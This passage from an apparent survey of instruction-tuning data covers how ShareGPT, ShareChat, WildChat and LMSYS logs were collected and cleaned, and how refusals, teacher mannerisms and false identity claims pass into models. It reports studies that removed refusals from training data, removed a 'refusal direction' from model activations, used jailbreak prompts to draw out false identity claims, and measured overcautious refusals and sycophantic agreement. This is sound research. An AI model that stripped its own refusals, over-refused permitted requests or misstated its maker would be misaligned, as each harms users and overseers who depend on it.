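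Yan and colleagues suspect that people share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, and cite ShareChat's low toxicity as a sign of this. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat. But it flagged 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, nearly the same as in ShareChat, though nobody selected those conversations for sharing. The evidence that sharing filters out abuse therefore depends largely on which service log one compares with ShareChat.

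People also share answers because they are bad. The description of *sharetrawl*, a larger collection last updated in September 2026, lists "outrageous" alongside interesting, impressive and funny as reasons for sharing. Language models flagged 6.15% of its conversations as harmful and gave 84% of those a misinformation label, although no person checked the labels. A shared link usually doesn't record why the user shared it, so a developer cannot easily separate the answers people admired from those they shared to mock.

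### An invented record in FastChat's cleaning script

ShareGPT stored conversations as HTML that included the words on ChatGPT's buttons. The Vicuna Team published its cleaning script in FastChat, an open-source toolkit.

Consider an invented record with five messages. A user asks for a Python function that doubles the amounts in a recipe, and ShareGPT stores the assistant's answer like this:

```html
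<div>2 / 3</div><p>This doubles every amount:</p><pre><div><span>python</span>
<span>Copy code</span></div><code>def double(xs): return [2 * x for x in xs]
</code></pre><div>Copy68 chars / 14 words</div>
```

The user then asks how much flour a double batch needs if the original takes three-eighths of a cup. The assistant replies "3 / 4 of a cup." The last message is the user's "Thanks!"

The script first checks the order of the speakers. It would have deleted an opening message from the assistant. Here it deletes the user's final message, "Thanks!", because there is no reply to learn from. The remaining four messages alternate correctly, and none contains "openai" or "chatgpt", either of which would have removed the whole conversation.

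The script next processes the text of the first answer. It deletes the opening `div` and `span` tags, which would otherwise spoil indentation and underscores in code, and converts the rest to markdown, a plain-text notation that marks code blocks with rows of backticks. The button's label is now between the word "python" and the function. The script uses a pattern to find and remove the label, keeps "python" as the block's language, and puts the function below it. It then removes "2 / 3" from the start of the answer and the character and word count from the end, leaving one sentence and a usable code block.

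ChatGPT displayed a counter, such as "2 / 3," when a user had asked it to answer again. A model should not learn to write this counter, but removing it from the data also removes a sign that the user may have been unhappy with another version of the answer.

The second answer had no counter, but it begins with two numbers separated by a slash, so the script treats "3 / 4" as a counter and deletes it, leaving "of a cup." No later rule detects the damage. The record passes the final length check, and the model trains on an answer without its number.

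Several other rules have similar weaknesses:

| Rule | What it misses | Good material it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "Copy code" inside code blocks | A label in a message with no code block | The same words in a programmer's own code |
| Delete "Copy68 chars / 14 words" | Numbers with a comma, such as 1,042 | Almost nothing |
| Require the speakers to alternate | A missing turn, because the order still looks right | A conversation in which the user sent two messages in a row |
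| Require at least 16 characters in total | A useless reply in a longer conversation | A complete exchange such as "7 x 8?" and "56" |
| End the conversation at an empty message | An error notice in place of an answer | All the good turns after the gap |
| Replace three line breaks with one | Page text that the conversion left in the answer | Blank lines between functions or paragraphs |

A version of FastChat with more comments addresses one of these gaps by discarding any conversation in which a reply begins with "Too many requests in 1 hour."

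### Blocked words and duplicates

The ban on "openai" and "chatgpt" is probably meant to stop a new model from introducing itself as ChatGPT. The Vicuna Team listed its model's trouble identifying itself as a limitation. But the rule applies to every message, including the user's, so the script removes a good conversation if it contains "thanks, ChatGPT", a request for help with a program that has the line `import openai`, or an essay about the AI industry that mentions OpenAI. The script searches the raw HTML before converting it, so even a link to OpenAI's website gets a conversation removed.

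The rule also misses many of ChatGPT's stock phrases. "As an AI language model, I cannot use lemon juice" passes because it contains neither word. "Chat GPT" and "Open AI", written with a space, pass too.

To find duplicates, the script compares the first request and first reply of each conversation after cleaning. If both are identical to those of an earlier record, it drops the new one without comparing the later turns. If someone shares a travel plan after two turns, continues for another eight, and shares the whole conversation again, the script keeps whichever record comes first in the file, so the eight additional turns may disappear. The rule also leaves most template-based near-duplicates in place, such as two requests for a product description that differ only in the product's name. It even keeps both conversations when the requests are identical but the answers differ slightly,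 which is common because ChatGPT rarely words an answer the same way twice.

FastChat also has optional filters. One keeps or removes conversations in a chosen language. It detects the language from the text of the whole conversation, so a dialogue in two languages counts as only one of them. Another filter drops any conversation that contains the same digit nine times in a row. According to the script's comments, this may remove good data, such as addresses with many zeros.

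### Long conversations in pieces

Many conversations exceeded Vicuna's training limit of 2,048 tokens, so the team split them between turns into segments that fit. Each segment after the first lacks the earlier text.

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and revises it over six turns, and the next segment opens with the request "Put back the second paragraph from my first version." The assistant could copy that paragraph from earlier in the original conversation, but the segment no longer includes the letter. Because the reply still contains the paragraph, the example teaches the model to invent text it has never seen instead of asking the user to paste the letter again.

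This could affect a large part of the data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes a later Vicuna dataset in which 125,000 cleaned conversations became 257,000 sequences. At most 125,000 of those sequences can start at the beginning of a conversation, so at least 132,000, or 51%, start partway through. Not all of these depend on the missing text, because people often change the subject or paste in new material, but openings like "make it shorter" make sense only with what came before.

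The same problem can occur without any cutting. A user on the forum of vLLM, a program for running language models, posted a ShareGPT record in a thread called *ShareGPT implementation*. The record opens with the assistant's story about a ship's captain, and the user then asks for a longer version. FastChat's rule for conversations that start with the assistant would delete the story and keep the request to expand it.

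A longer context limit reduces the number of cuts. LMSYS's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (June 2023) described reusing Vicuna's conversations with a limit of 16,000 tokens, about eight times the original. Text beyond that limit was lost, but far more of the later turns kept the earlier text they refer to.

### Several datasets called ShareGPT

The Vicuna Team said that it had no plans to release its conversations, and restricted its online demo to non-commercial use under conditions that included OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices. Other collections circulated anyway. One of them, the "unfiltered" version, was still in use in October 2026, when Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, used it to study whether a classifier could tell which dataset a user's messages came from. The name ShareGPT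 can therefore refer to quite different files:

| Version | Size | Preparation or contents |
|---|---|---|
| First Vicuna data | About 70,000 conversations | Markdown in place of HTML, some low-quality or inappropriate samples removed, long conversations cut |
| Later Vicuna data, "All" | 125,000 conversations in 257,000 sequences | The same steps on a larger collection |
| Later Vicuna data, "Single" | 257,000 sequences | First turns only |
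| Later Vicuna data, "Selected" | 3,000 sequences | At least three turns with GPT-4's replies, one from each of 3,000 clusters |
| Public release described by Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 90,000 conversations | Conversations released before the interface closed |
| Version counted by Yan and colleagues | 94,145 conversations | 330,239 turns in 41 languages |
| Version used by Wang and colleagues | 168,864 examples | An average of 3.2 turns |
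| "Unfiltered" version used by Suh and Chang | 76,920 records | 54,352 records in English |

Some of these releases may overlap almost completely, such as those of 90,000 and 94,145. Others differ in ways that matter for training. Vicuna's developers made "Single" and "Selected" to compare datasets of different sizes and kinds, and "Selected" favours long dialogues with the stronger teacher model. "Single" has 257,000 first turns from only 125,000 conversations, so it probably contains the first turn of every segment rather than of every conversation, including requests to revise text that is no longer there. Du and colleagues measured a drop in MT-Bench score after tuning on ShareGPT, but because the releases differ, such a result applies to one version and the way its makers cleaned it.

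The label "unfiltered" is especially confusing because it describes the behaviour the developer wants from the model, while the data have gone through an extra filter. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford explains that some developers removed refusals from training data because they did not want their models to inherit OpenAI's judgement about which requests to answer, particularly for fiction and research. He labelled another dataset "unfiltered" after removing its refusals. The ShareGPT version probably got its name in the same way, since Hartford mentions earlier work of this kind on Vicuna.

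If a developer filters out refusals by deleting whole conversations, the requests that ChatGPT turned down disappear too. Anyone who then uses the dataset to study what people ask chatbots will underestimate how often they make requests that chatbots tend to refuse.

### How ShareChat collected later conversations

By the time Yan and colleagues assembled ShareChat, chatbot companies had built sharing into their products, so no single extension held the conversations. Yan and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for addresses that matched each company's format for shared links. They found conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dated from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of them and Claude for less than 1%. The collection can include only links the archive recorded, so its contents depend on the archive's coverage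 as well as users' decisions to share.

For each link, a program opened the page in an automated browser, read the displayed HTML and converted it into a structured record. The program clicked to reveal hidden content, such as the reasoning Claude wrote before its answer. The records preserve this reasoning for Claude and Grok, cited sources for Grok and Perplexity, message times for ChatGPT and Grok, and code documents for Claude. A collection that stores only plain text either loses these elements or mixes them into the reply, where a cleaning script has to search for them.

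The researchers then used Presidio, a Microsoft tool for finding personal details, and replaced names, phone numbers, web addresses and similar items with a single placeholder. They kept a conversation only if more than half its messages were in one of 11 languages that the tool supports. The filtering removed 104,823 of about 1.3 million messages, or 8%, leaving 1.2 million. Yan and colleagues report 660,293 turns for ShareChat, which would be about 1.32 million messages at two per turn, so the released files probably contain about 9% fewer messages than that.

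To check the redaction, the researchers had another language model examine every message. It flagged 63,504 (4.9%) as possibly still containing personal details. The researchers read 50 of the flagged entries and found that only 3.7% of the warnings were correct. If that rate holds, about 2,350 of the flagged messages still contain personal details. There may be more among the unflagged messages, which the researchers did not report sampling.

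The check also did not measure how much harmless text the tool had removed, which could matter more for training. Suh and Chang found placeholders for redacted text, web addresses or dates in 50.2% of ShareChat conversations. Because names, addresses and card numbers all become the same placeholder, a reader often cannot tell what was there. If the placeholder appears in an assistant's reply, a model trained on the conversation learns to write it. Instruction tuning on ShareChat would therefore need another cleaning step to deal with the placeholders.

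*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat to 244,484 conversations on nine platforms and takes 31% of its links from ShareChat's list. Its maintainers also search code repositories, social networks and forums, and update the collection every week. They keep offensive and harmful output, except child-safety material, for safety research, and tell users to apply their own filters before training on the collection. Anyone who finds their own conversation in it can ask the maintainers to remove it, and they then delete it from earlier versions too.

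## How stock phrases, refusals and teacher mannerisms pass into models

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusually clear case of a chatbot picking up flaws from its training conversations. A team at Hugging Face tuned Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model, on all of UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated. The resulting model tended to get capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

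The team looked for the cause in the data. They corrected the capitalization in about 5% of it, used several filters to remove unhelpful and unwanted answers, and kept about 200,000 dialogues, roughly a seventh of the original. They made these changes together, so nobody knows how much each one helped or whether a random seventh of UltraChat would have done nearly as well. The paper doesn't report how often either habit occurred before or after the changes.

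GPT-3.5 probably wrote many of its disclaimers in reply to questions about its own life or opinions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) did not test disclaimers, but it suggests how they could spread to answers on unrelated topics such as car cleaning. The researchers deleted the requests from three instruction datasets and trained models on the answers alone. Human evaluators accepted 90% of the answers from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained this way, although the pretrained model rarely gave a valid answer. So tuning seems to teach a model a good deal about what answers look like in general, and a pretrained model seems able to fit an answer to a request already. A disclaimer that is common among the answers could then become part of the model's general manner. The requests do have some effect, since in about 60% of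 comparisons GPT-4 preferred the Gemma models trained with them.

### Training without refusals

Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *The Poison of Alignment*, removed refusals from a dataset and measured the effect. Their conversations came from GoatChat, a chatbot app with more than 3 million users. They dropped chats in which the user's and the assistant's messages did not pair up, along with very short messages, repeated queries and chats that mixed languages. They then added Guanaco, a public instruction dataset, and removed duplicates, which made up 17.4% of the total. Finally, they deleted what they call aligned answers, mostly replies that withheld the information the user had asked for. This last step removed about a third of the data.

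They tuned Llama 2 7B once on the data with these answers and once without them:

| Test | Before tuning | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

The model trained without refusals did better on all four tests than the one trained with them. Bekbayev and colleagues report relative gains of 4% to 33%, but the largest gain amounts to only five more HumanEval problems solved, 20 out of 164 instead of 15. The pretrained model had solved 23, and it also did better on DROP than the model trained without refusals.

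The difference in dataset size seriously complicates the comparison. On HumanEval and DROP, tuning on either dataset lowered the score, so a model trained on a third less data might lose less regardless of what was removed. Bekbayev and colleagues had noticed that quality fell when they trained for more than one pass over the data. They did not test a randomly chosen two-thirds of the data, which would have shown whether size alone explained the difference. Size is a weaker explanation for MMLU, where the model trained without refusals beat the pretrained model by more than three points. Refusals may have harmed performance there, perhaps because the model learned to turn down exam questions. The paper does not report how many wrong answers were refusals or describe the rule used to identify refusals in the data.

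None of the four tests measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so the results support removing needless refusals much more than removing all refusals.

### The case for keeping some refusals

A model that imitates ChatGPT also picks up some of its caution. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's open model LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to abusive text. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers made the model's text less toxic, because it learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. A developer who removes every refusal from such data probably gives up part of this benefit.

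A developer can instead delete the accidental refusals and write new ones for requests that should be refused. An and colleagues added 100, 200 or 500 refusals, each stating the safety rule behind it, to the thousand answers in LIMA, a small, carefully chosen instruction dataset. Models trained without the matching requests still learned to reject unsafe ones, at rates approaching those of models trained on complete pairs. The stated reasons probably helped, because a bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" doesn't indicate which requests it applies to.

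Refusals can also spread to harmless requests. An and colleagues tested for this with the harmless part of XSTest, which includes innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones. They found no substantial difference in false refusals between models trained on requests and answers together and models trained on answers alone. This comparison does not show that false refusals were rare.

Recent commercial models vary widely in what they refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models almost never agreed to write persuasive text on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request in the test, without a jailbreak prompt. These companies train their models in several stages on private data, so the gap can't be attributed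 to refusals in instruction tuning. It does show that current models can refuse too little as well as refuse needlessly.

### Refusals before instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is not the only source of refusals, because pretrained models also refuse some requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained models and to the chat version of each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the pretrained models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

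ChatGPT's answers on web pages may have taught some models to refuse, but they cannot explain all of the refusals. Two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, and their developers may also have filtered the pretraining text or added chatbot-style examples to it. But LLaMA 1 7B was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13%. When the prompt also described a polite and helpful assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request. Many of its refusals were claims that it could not understand or do the task, so the exact rates mean little.

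LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna 7B, a version of LLaMA tuned on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, refused with long, moralising explanations. Pretraining had already given LLaMA some tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the moralising style probably came from the ChatGPT conversations. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so part of the difference may reflect its limited ability.

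Kissane and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". When they added this direction to the activity of the pretrained models, they refused more than 88% of harmful requests. When the researchers removed it from Gemma and Qwen, refusals nearly disappeared. A direction taken from the chat version also worked in the pretrained version, which suggests that tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. Removing the direction did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing, so tuning may have changed that model more deeply.

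Deleting refusals from an instruction dataset removes examples that would strengthen a model's tendency to refuse and teach it a particular wording. The model may still refuse some requests, because the tendency may not come only from that dataset.

### Imitating a teacher's style

The lecture in Vicuna's refusals is one example of a student model copying its teacher's manner. Gudibande and colleagues measured this copying more broadly. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 examples from ShareGPT with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained models on increasing amounts of this data and compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's. The last column below compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

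| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | -0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

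After training on 20 million tokens, the imitation model's answers sounded as confident as ChatGPT's, but its use of lists was only about halfway to ChatGPT's. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

Tuning improved the models' style but not their knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 17 to 10 after tuning, and the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 20 to 15. In one example, the imitation model answered a technical question about reinforcement learning in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. A rater who did not know the subject could easily have preferred either answer.

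Models could still learn facts from ChatGPT's answers when those answers closely matched the test. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the two models' scores to 22 and 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. The mismatch between broad conversation data and a specific test was therefore at least as much of a problem as imitation itself.

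The result on style has held up well, and the measurements of wording below show the same pattern in much newer models. The pessimism about ability now needs more qualification. The experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters and at most 150 million tokens of imitation data, and Lambert reports that large model-generated datasets have since become the best choice for most tasks. A strong pretrained model can already have the knowledge to support a confident answer, but the confidence it copies from its teacher is misplaced when it lacks that knowledge.

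### Borrowed words and invented facts

A model can copy more than tone from its training answers. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* compares two ways of tuning Llama 2. Full tuning changes all or most of the model's parameters, while LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, learns a small adjustment to them. The researchers compared models tuned each way with the pretrained model, token by token, as Lin and colleagues had done.

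LoRA tuning mostly changed the first 5% of each sentence, and the shifted tokens were mainly opening and style words such as "However" and "typically". Full tuning changed words throughout the sentence. Enlarging the dataset from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 did not clearly improve the quality of LoRA models, presumably because a thousand examples are enough to learn how answers begin. The study used answers to single requests, so it does not show how these effects develop over a longer conversation.

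Four experts then marked phrases that were false or useless to the person asking. About 72% of the marked phrases from fully tuned models also occurred in the tuning data. This figure is hard to interpret by itself, since many correct phrases must occur there too. The experts therefore read the matching training examples and judged whether the model had taken the phrase from a related idea. They concluded that it had for 87% of 1,000 phrases under full tuning, but for only 13.9% of 500 under LoRA.

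Asked what causes the northern lights, one fully tuned model listed places to see them, which it had taken from a training example about a different question. Another, asked about the largest and shortest English words, reused text from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The researchers call these links causal, but they did not retrain a model without the suspected examples to see whether the error disappeared. Still, coincidental matches should be about as common under either method, so the large gap between the two methods is more informative than the 87%.

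Long training answers made the problem worse, since a thorough style helps only a model that knows enough to write at length. When the researchers had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers, the model trained on the short versions scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, though it covered subjects in less depth.

LoRA avoided most of the borrowed facts, but it is unlikely to prevent a model from learning a stock disclaimer such as "As an AI language model", because LoRA learns how sentences open.

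### Why models name another company

Some chatbots wrongly say that another company made them. A model has no independent knowledge of its maker, so its answer must come from training text or the prompt. If a tuning dataset contains ChatGPT's reply "I was developed by OpenAI", the masked loss trains the student to write it, unless a filter such as FastChat's removes the conversation first. But web pages also quote such replies, so a model could learn the claim in pretraining even if its developer never tuned it on ChatGPT's conversations.

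Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. Users had previously noticed Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, apparently saying that OpenAI had developed it, and Google's Gemini Pro claiming in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. The researchers found that the confused models' outputs were quite different from those of the models they named, and concluded that the confused models were hallucinating and were not copies. This is good evidence against the suspicion that a company had relabeled someone else's model. It doesn't rule out training on another model's answers, because a model with its own pretraining can learn a sentence from ChatGPT and still write differently overall.

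Comparing models before and after tuning gives more direct evidence about the source of false identity claims. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a program that repeatedly rewrote jailbreak prompts to draw out such claims. The pretrained Qwen 2.5 7B falsely claimed to be another known model in 20.8% of attempts, and the tuned version did so in 0.1%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 28.8% to 8.2%. The rate also fell in the other three models tested both before and after tuning.

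These models gave false names less often after tuning, which suggests that the errors came mainly from pretraining and that tuning partly corrected them. If the tuning data had been the main source, the rates should have risen. The drop may be exaggerated, because pretrained models are more inclined to go along with whatever a prompt implies. Lee and colleagues treat identity errors as a sign of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. But ordinary web text could produce the same errors without deliberate distillation, so a false name is weak evidence of what a developer did.

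The wording of a question has a large effect on which model a chatbot claims to be. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, when asked which version of Claude it was, typically answered that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it. Fame may also influence which model a chatbot names as the author of a text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most models favoured GPT and Claude when guessing which model wrote a text. The study's preferred explanation is that models associate good writing with a few leading families.

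Models still make identity errors. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models (27%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The share was almost the same in 2024, although the two studies used different models and questions. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models in August 2026 with indirect questions, such as how a museum sign would describe the model's developer. If a model avoided the question, a second model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. The rate of direct false claims ranged from 0% to 82%, and most of these claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

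The rate sometimes differed sharply between successive versions of a model. It fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Better identity training is a plausible cause, but Krishna and Jain could not confirm it and describe their results as correlational. They also left the final verdicts to an LLM judge, which was inconsistent about whether a false claim was direct or hinted at. The large differences between versions are probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

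### Overused words and phrases

A filter can search for "As an AI language model" because the phrase is rarely useful, but many later mannerisms consist of ordinary words that a model uses too often. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 stories from each model with human writing. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do, and the word sequence "heart hammered ribs" (counted after removing small words such as "against") about 1,200 times as often. Models from the same family shared many of these patterns, which differed between families.

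Such ratios can be very large because the human or pretrained rate is close to zero. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. The adjective "nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. But the pretrained model wrote only about 2.3 million words, so it used "nuanced" only once or twice. The overall pattern is much better supported, because of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the pretrained one, 813 were also significantly more common in its output than in the human-written abstracts.

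Juzek and Ward suspect that preference training, in which people or models choose between answers, contributes more to the overuse of certain words than instruction tuning does. They showed pairs of abstracts to paid raters, mostly from Africa, and found that raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. An earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), also found results consistent with a role for human feedback. But the tuned Llama had gone through both kinds of training, so comparing it with the pretrained version cannot separate their effects.

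Models whose developers publish every stage of training make that separation possible. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". It ranked only 113th in ordinary frequency among the 122 different words they gave, so the models were not simply repeating a common word. Parikh then followed OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, through its training and measured, in bits, how surprising its answers to 96 such prompts were, given what the other models said. A drop of one bit means that the answers became about twice as common among the other models. The score fell from 5.88 to 2.44 with instruction tuning, and only to 2.15 in the later stages. OLMo picked "serendipity" in none of 199 answers before instruction tuning and in 27 of 198 afterwards.

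"Serendipity" appears in 395 of the 2.15 million tuning examples, or about 0.02%. A developer who searched the data for overused words would hardly have noticed it. In the disclaimer calculation, a model repeated a phrase often only if the phrase was common in answers to a certain kind of request. Perhaps "serendipity" is common in the few examples that ask for an arbitrary word, or perhaps tuning brought out a preference from pretraining. The overall count cannot distinguish these explanations, and it is a poor guide to how often the model will use the word.

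Other habits seem to depend on more than one training stage. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines a Mandarin construction that means "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. In open models, instruction tuning and preference training both tended to increase its use, but ten of the twelve versions examined stayed below 0.5 uses per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in the human texts. These open training stages therefore did not reproduce the commercial models' overuse. Reward models, which score answers during preference training, are one possible cause. Three of the five tested preferred "not X, but Y" to the same content in the order "Y, not X", even when the correction was unnecessary.

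They also had another language model label 307 uses in context. Only 1.3% were wrong, while 52.8% were correct but unneeded, for example because nobody had suggested X. The remaining 46% corrected something that was a real possibility in context. A filter that deletes every answer with this construction would therefore remove many good corrections. Counting phrases also cannot detect the more serious fault of agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) separates the two problems, because judging agreement requires checking what the model endorsed against the facts.

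Developers can also reduce a habit after training. Paech and colleagues built a program that checks a model's output as it is generated, goes back when a banned phrase appears, and replaces the phrase's first token with a different one. This removed every banned phrase without lowering writing quality, but cut generation speed by 69% to 96%. They then used the program's corrections to train Gemma 3 12B at the points where a banned phrase would begin. This made the banned phrases 83% to 92% less frequent and kept quality within 1% of the original. Direct preference optimization on the same corrections removed slightly fewer phrases and lowered writing quality by 6 to 15 points.

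Telling a model to avoid clichés is less reliable. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), one such instruction raised the share of stories with a repeated type of opening from 32.5% to 53.8% in one test. Training Gemma with the Antislop method halved the concentration of its English openings but left its most common Spanish opening as frequent as before.

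## Public chat-service logs from 2023 to 2026: templates, sexual content and private details

ShareGPT contains conversations that someone chose to publish, while a service log also contains conversations that people would probably never have shared and requests that programs sent automatically. The two best-known public logs are LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each with about a million conversations. Researchers built both by offering free chatbots to people who agreed to the release of what they wrote. These terms strongly affected who used the services and what they used them for.

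### Free chatbots in exchange for data

From April to August 2023, the group behind Vicuna ran a website where anyone could use 25 language models for free without registering. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two models of their choice, or compare two anonymous models in a contest called Chatbot Arena. They consented to the release of their conversations by accepting the site's terms of use. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* describes the resulting dataset of a million conversations from about 210,000 internet addresses. Almost half are with Vicuna-13B, because Vicuna was the site's default. The researchers tried to remove conversations with personal details and attached the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier to each message. They kept unsafe, repeated and low-quality conversations so that the data would reflect what the site received.

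*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two chatbots on Hugging Face's website, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Users needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) still wonder how many users read or fully understood the agreement. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025.

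Most of the LMSYS site's users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try new models. Zhao and colleagues expect that many users of their own service worked in IT, and note that people posted links to it in several Reddit communities. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a service requiring registration. Programmers could also use a free chatbot that required no account to process text in bulk.

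The collection method also affected the answers. In WildChat's logs, GPT-4 sometimes identifies itself as GPT-3. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset, explains on WildChat's website that GPT-4 could misidentify itself because it was trained mostly on text written before its release. On ChatGPT's own website, it gave its version correctly, perhaps because OpenAI added hidden instructions there. A model trained on these logs can therefore learn a false identity claim that ordinary ChatGPT users would not have seen.

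### Thousands of copies of one request

To find out what people asked on the LMSYS site, its researchers sorted the user messages from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by meaning. Two clusters contained many messages that followed a single template. The researchers suspect that scripts submitted these messages in batches, and warn that the clusters may not reflect the topics of real-world use.

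Before comparing seven datasets of English conversations, Suh and Chang removed conversations with identical user messages and those whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the same dataset. They also removed overlaps between datasets.

| Dataset | English conversations | Left after filtering | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 766,545 | 415,087 | 46% |
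| WildChat, first release | 473,246 | 285,771 | 40% |
| WildChat-4.8M | 1,672,053 | 225,212 | 87% |
| ShareGPT | 54,352 | 50,790 | 7% |
| ShareChat | 79,453 | 75,254 | 5% |

The user-shared datasets lost very little, presumably because few people publish the same request many times. Overlap with the first release explains some of WildChat-4.8M's loss, but not most of it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports each step separately. Removing duplicates, conversations from the first release and conversations in other languages left 1,016,665 conversations. A similar seven-word filter then cut these to 247,830, a loss of 76%.

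Such a filter probably removes some ordinary requests too, because requests with nothing else in common can begin with the seven words "I want you to act as a". *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) used a stricter definition, counting a template only when at least 100 conversations shared their first 500 characters. It still found 774 templates, and conversations that used them make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M.

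The most common template, used in 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for an online game. A program very likely passed players' messages to the free service. The next, used in 145,547, is a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Others are for translating recipes, checking whether a text is a job advertisement, or labeling names in financial documents. Two templates, used in about 65,000 conversations in total, are requests for synthetic data or sets of questions with worked answers, so some users were probably generating training data for other models. Nearly all of the ten most common templates occurred in sudden bursts after September 2024, and Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything after that month from their main analysis. Removing the templates alone reduced the bursts by more than half but left unusually high numbers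 of users and conversations.

Templates affect instruction tuning because every copy of a template adds to the loss. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one that occurs in as many as 81,196 conversations in the first WildChat release. If a developer trained on the whole release, that template would account for about 8% of the conversations, even though a few hundred examples might be enough to teach the task.

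### Scripts and devoted users

It is hard to remove scripted accounts without also removing people who repeat themselves. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a program that cuts each user's messages into overlapping pieces of 120 characters. It marks an account as scripted if the same piece appears in at least eight messages, or in at least five if the repetition also covers enough text. The program removed 5,777 WildChat accounts and left 92,557, counting each IP address as an account because the service had no registration.

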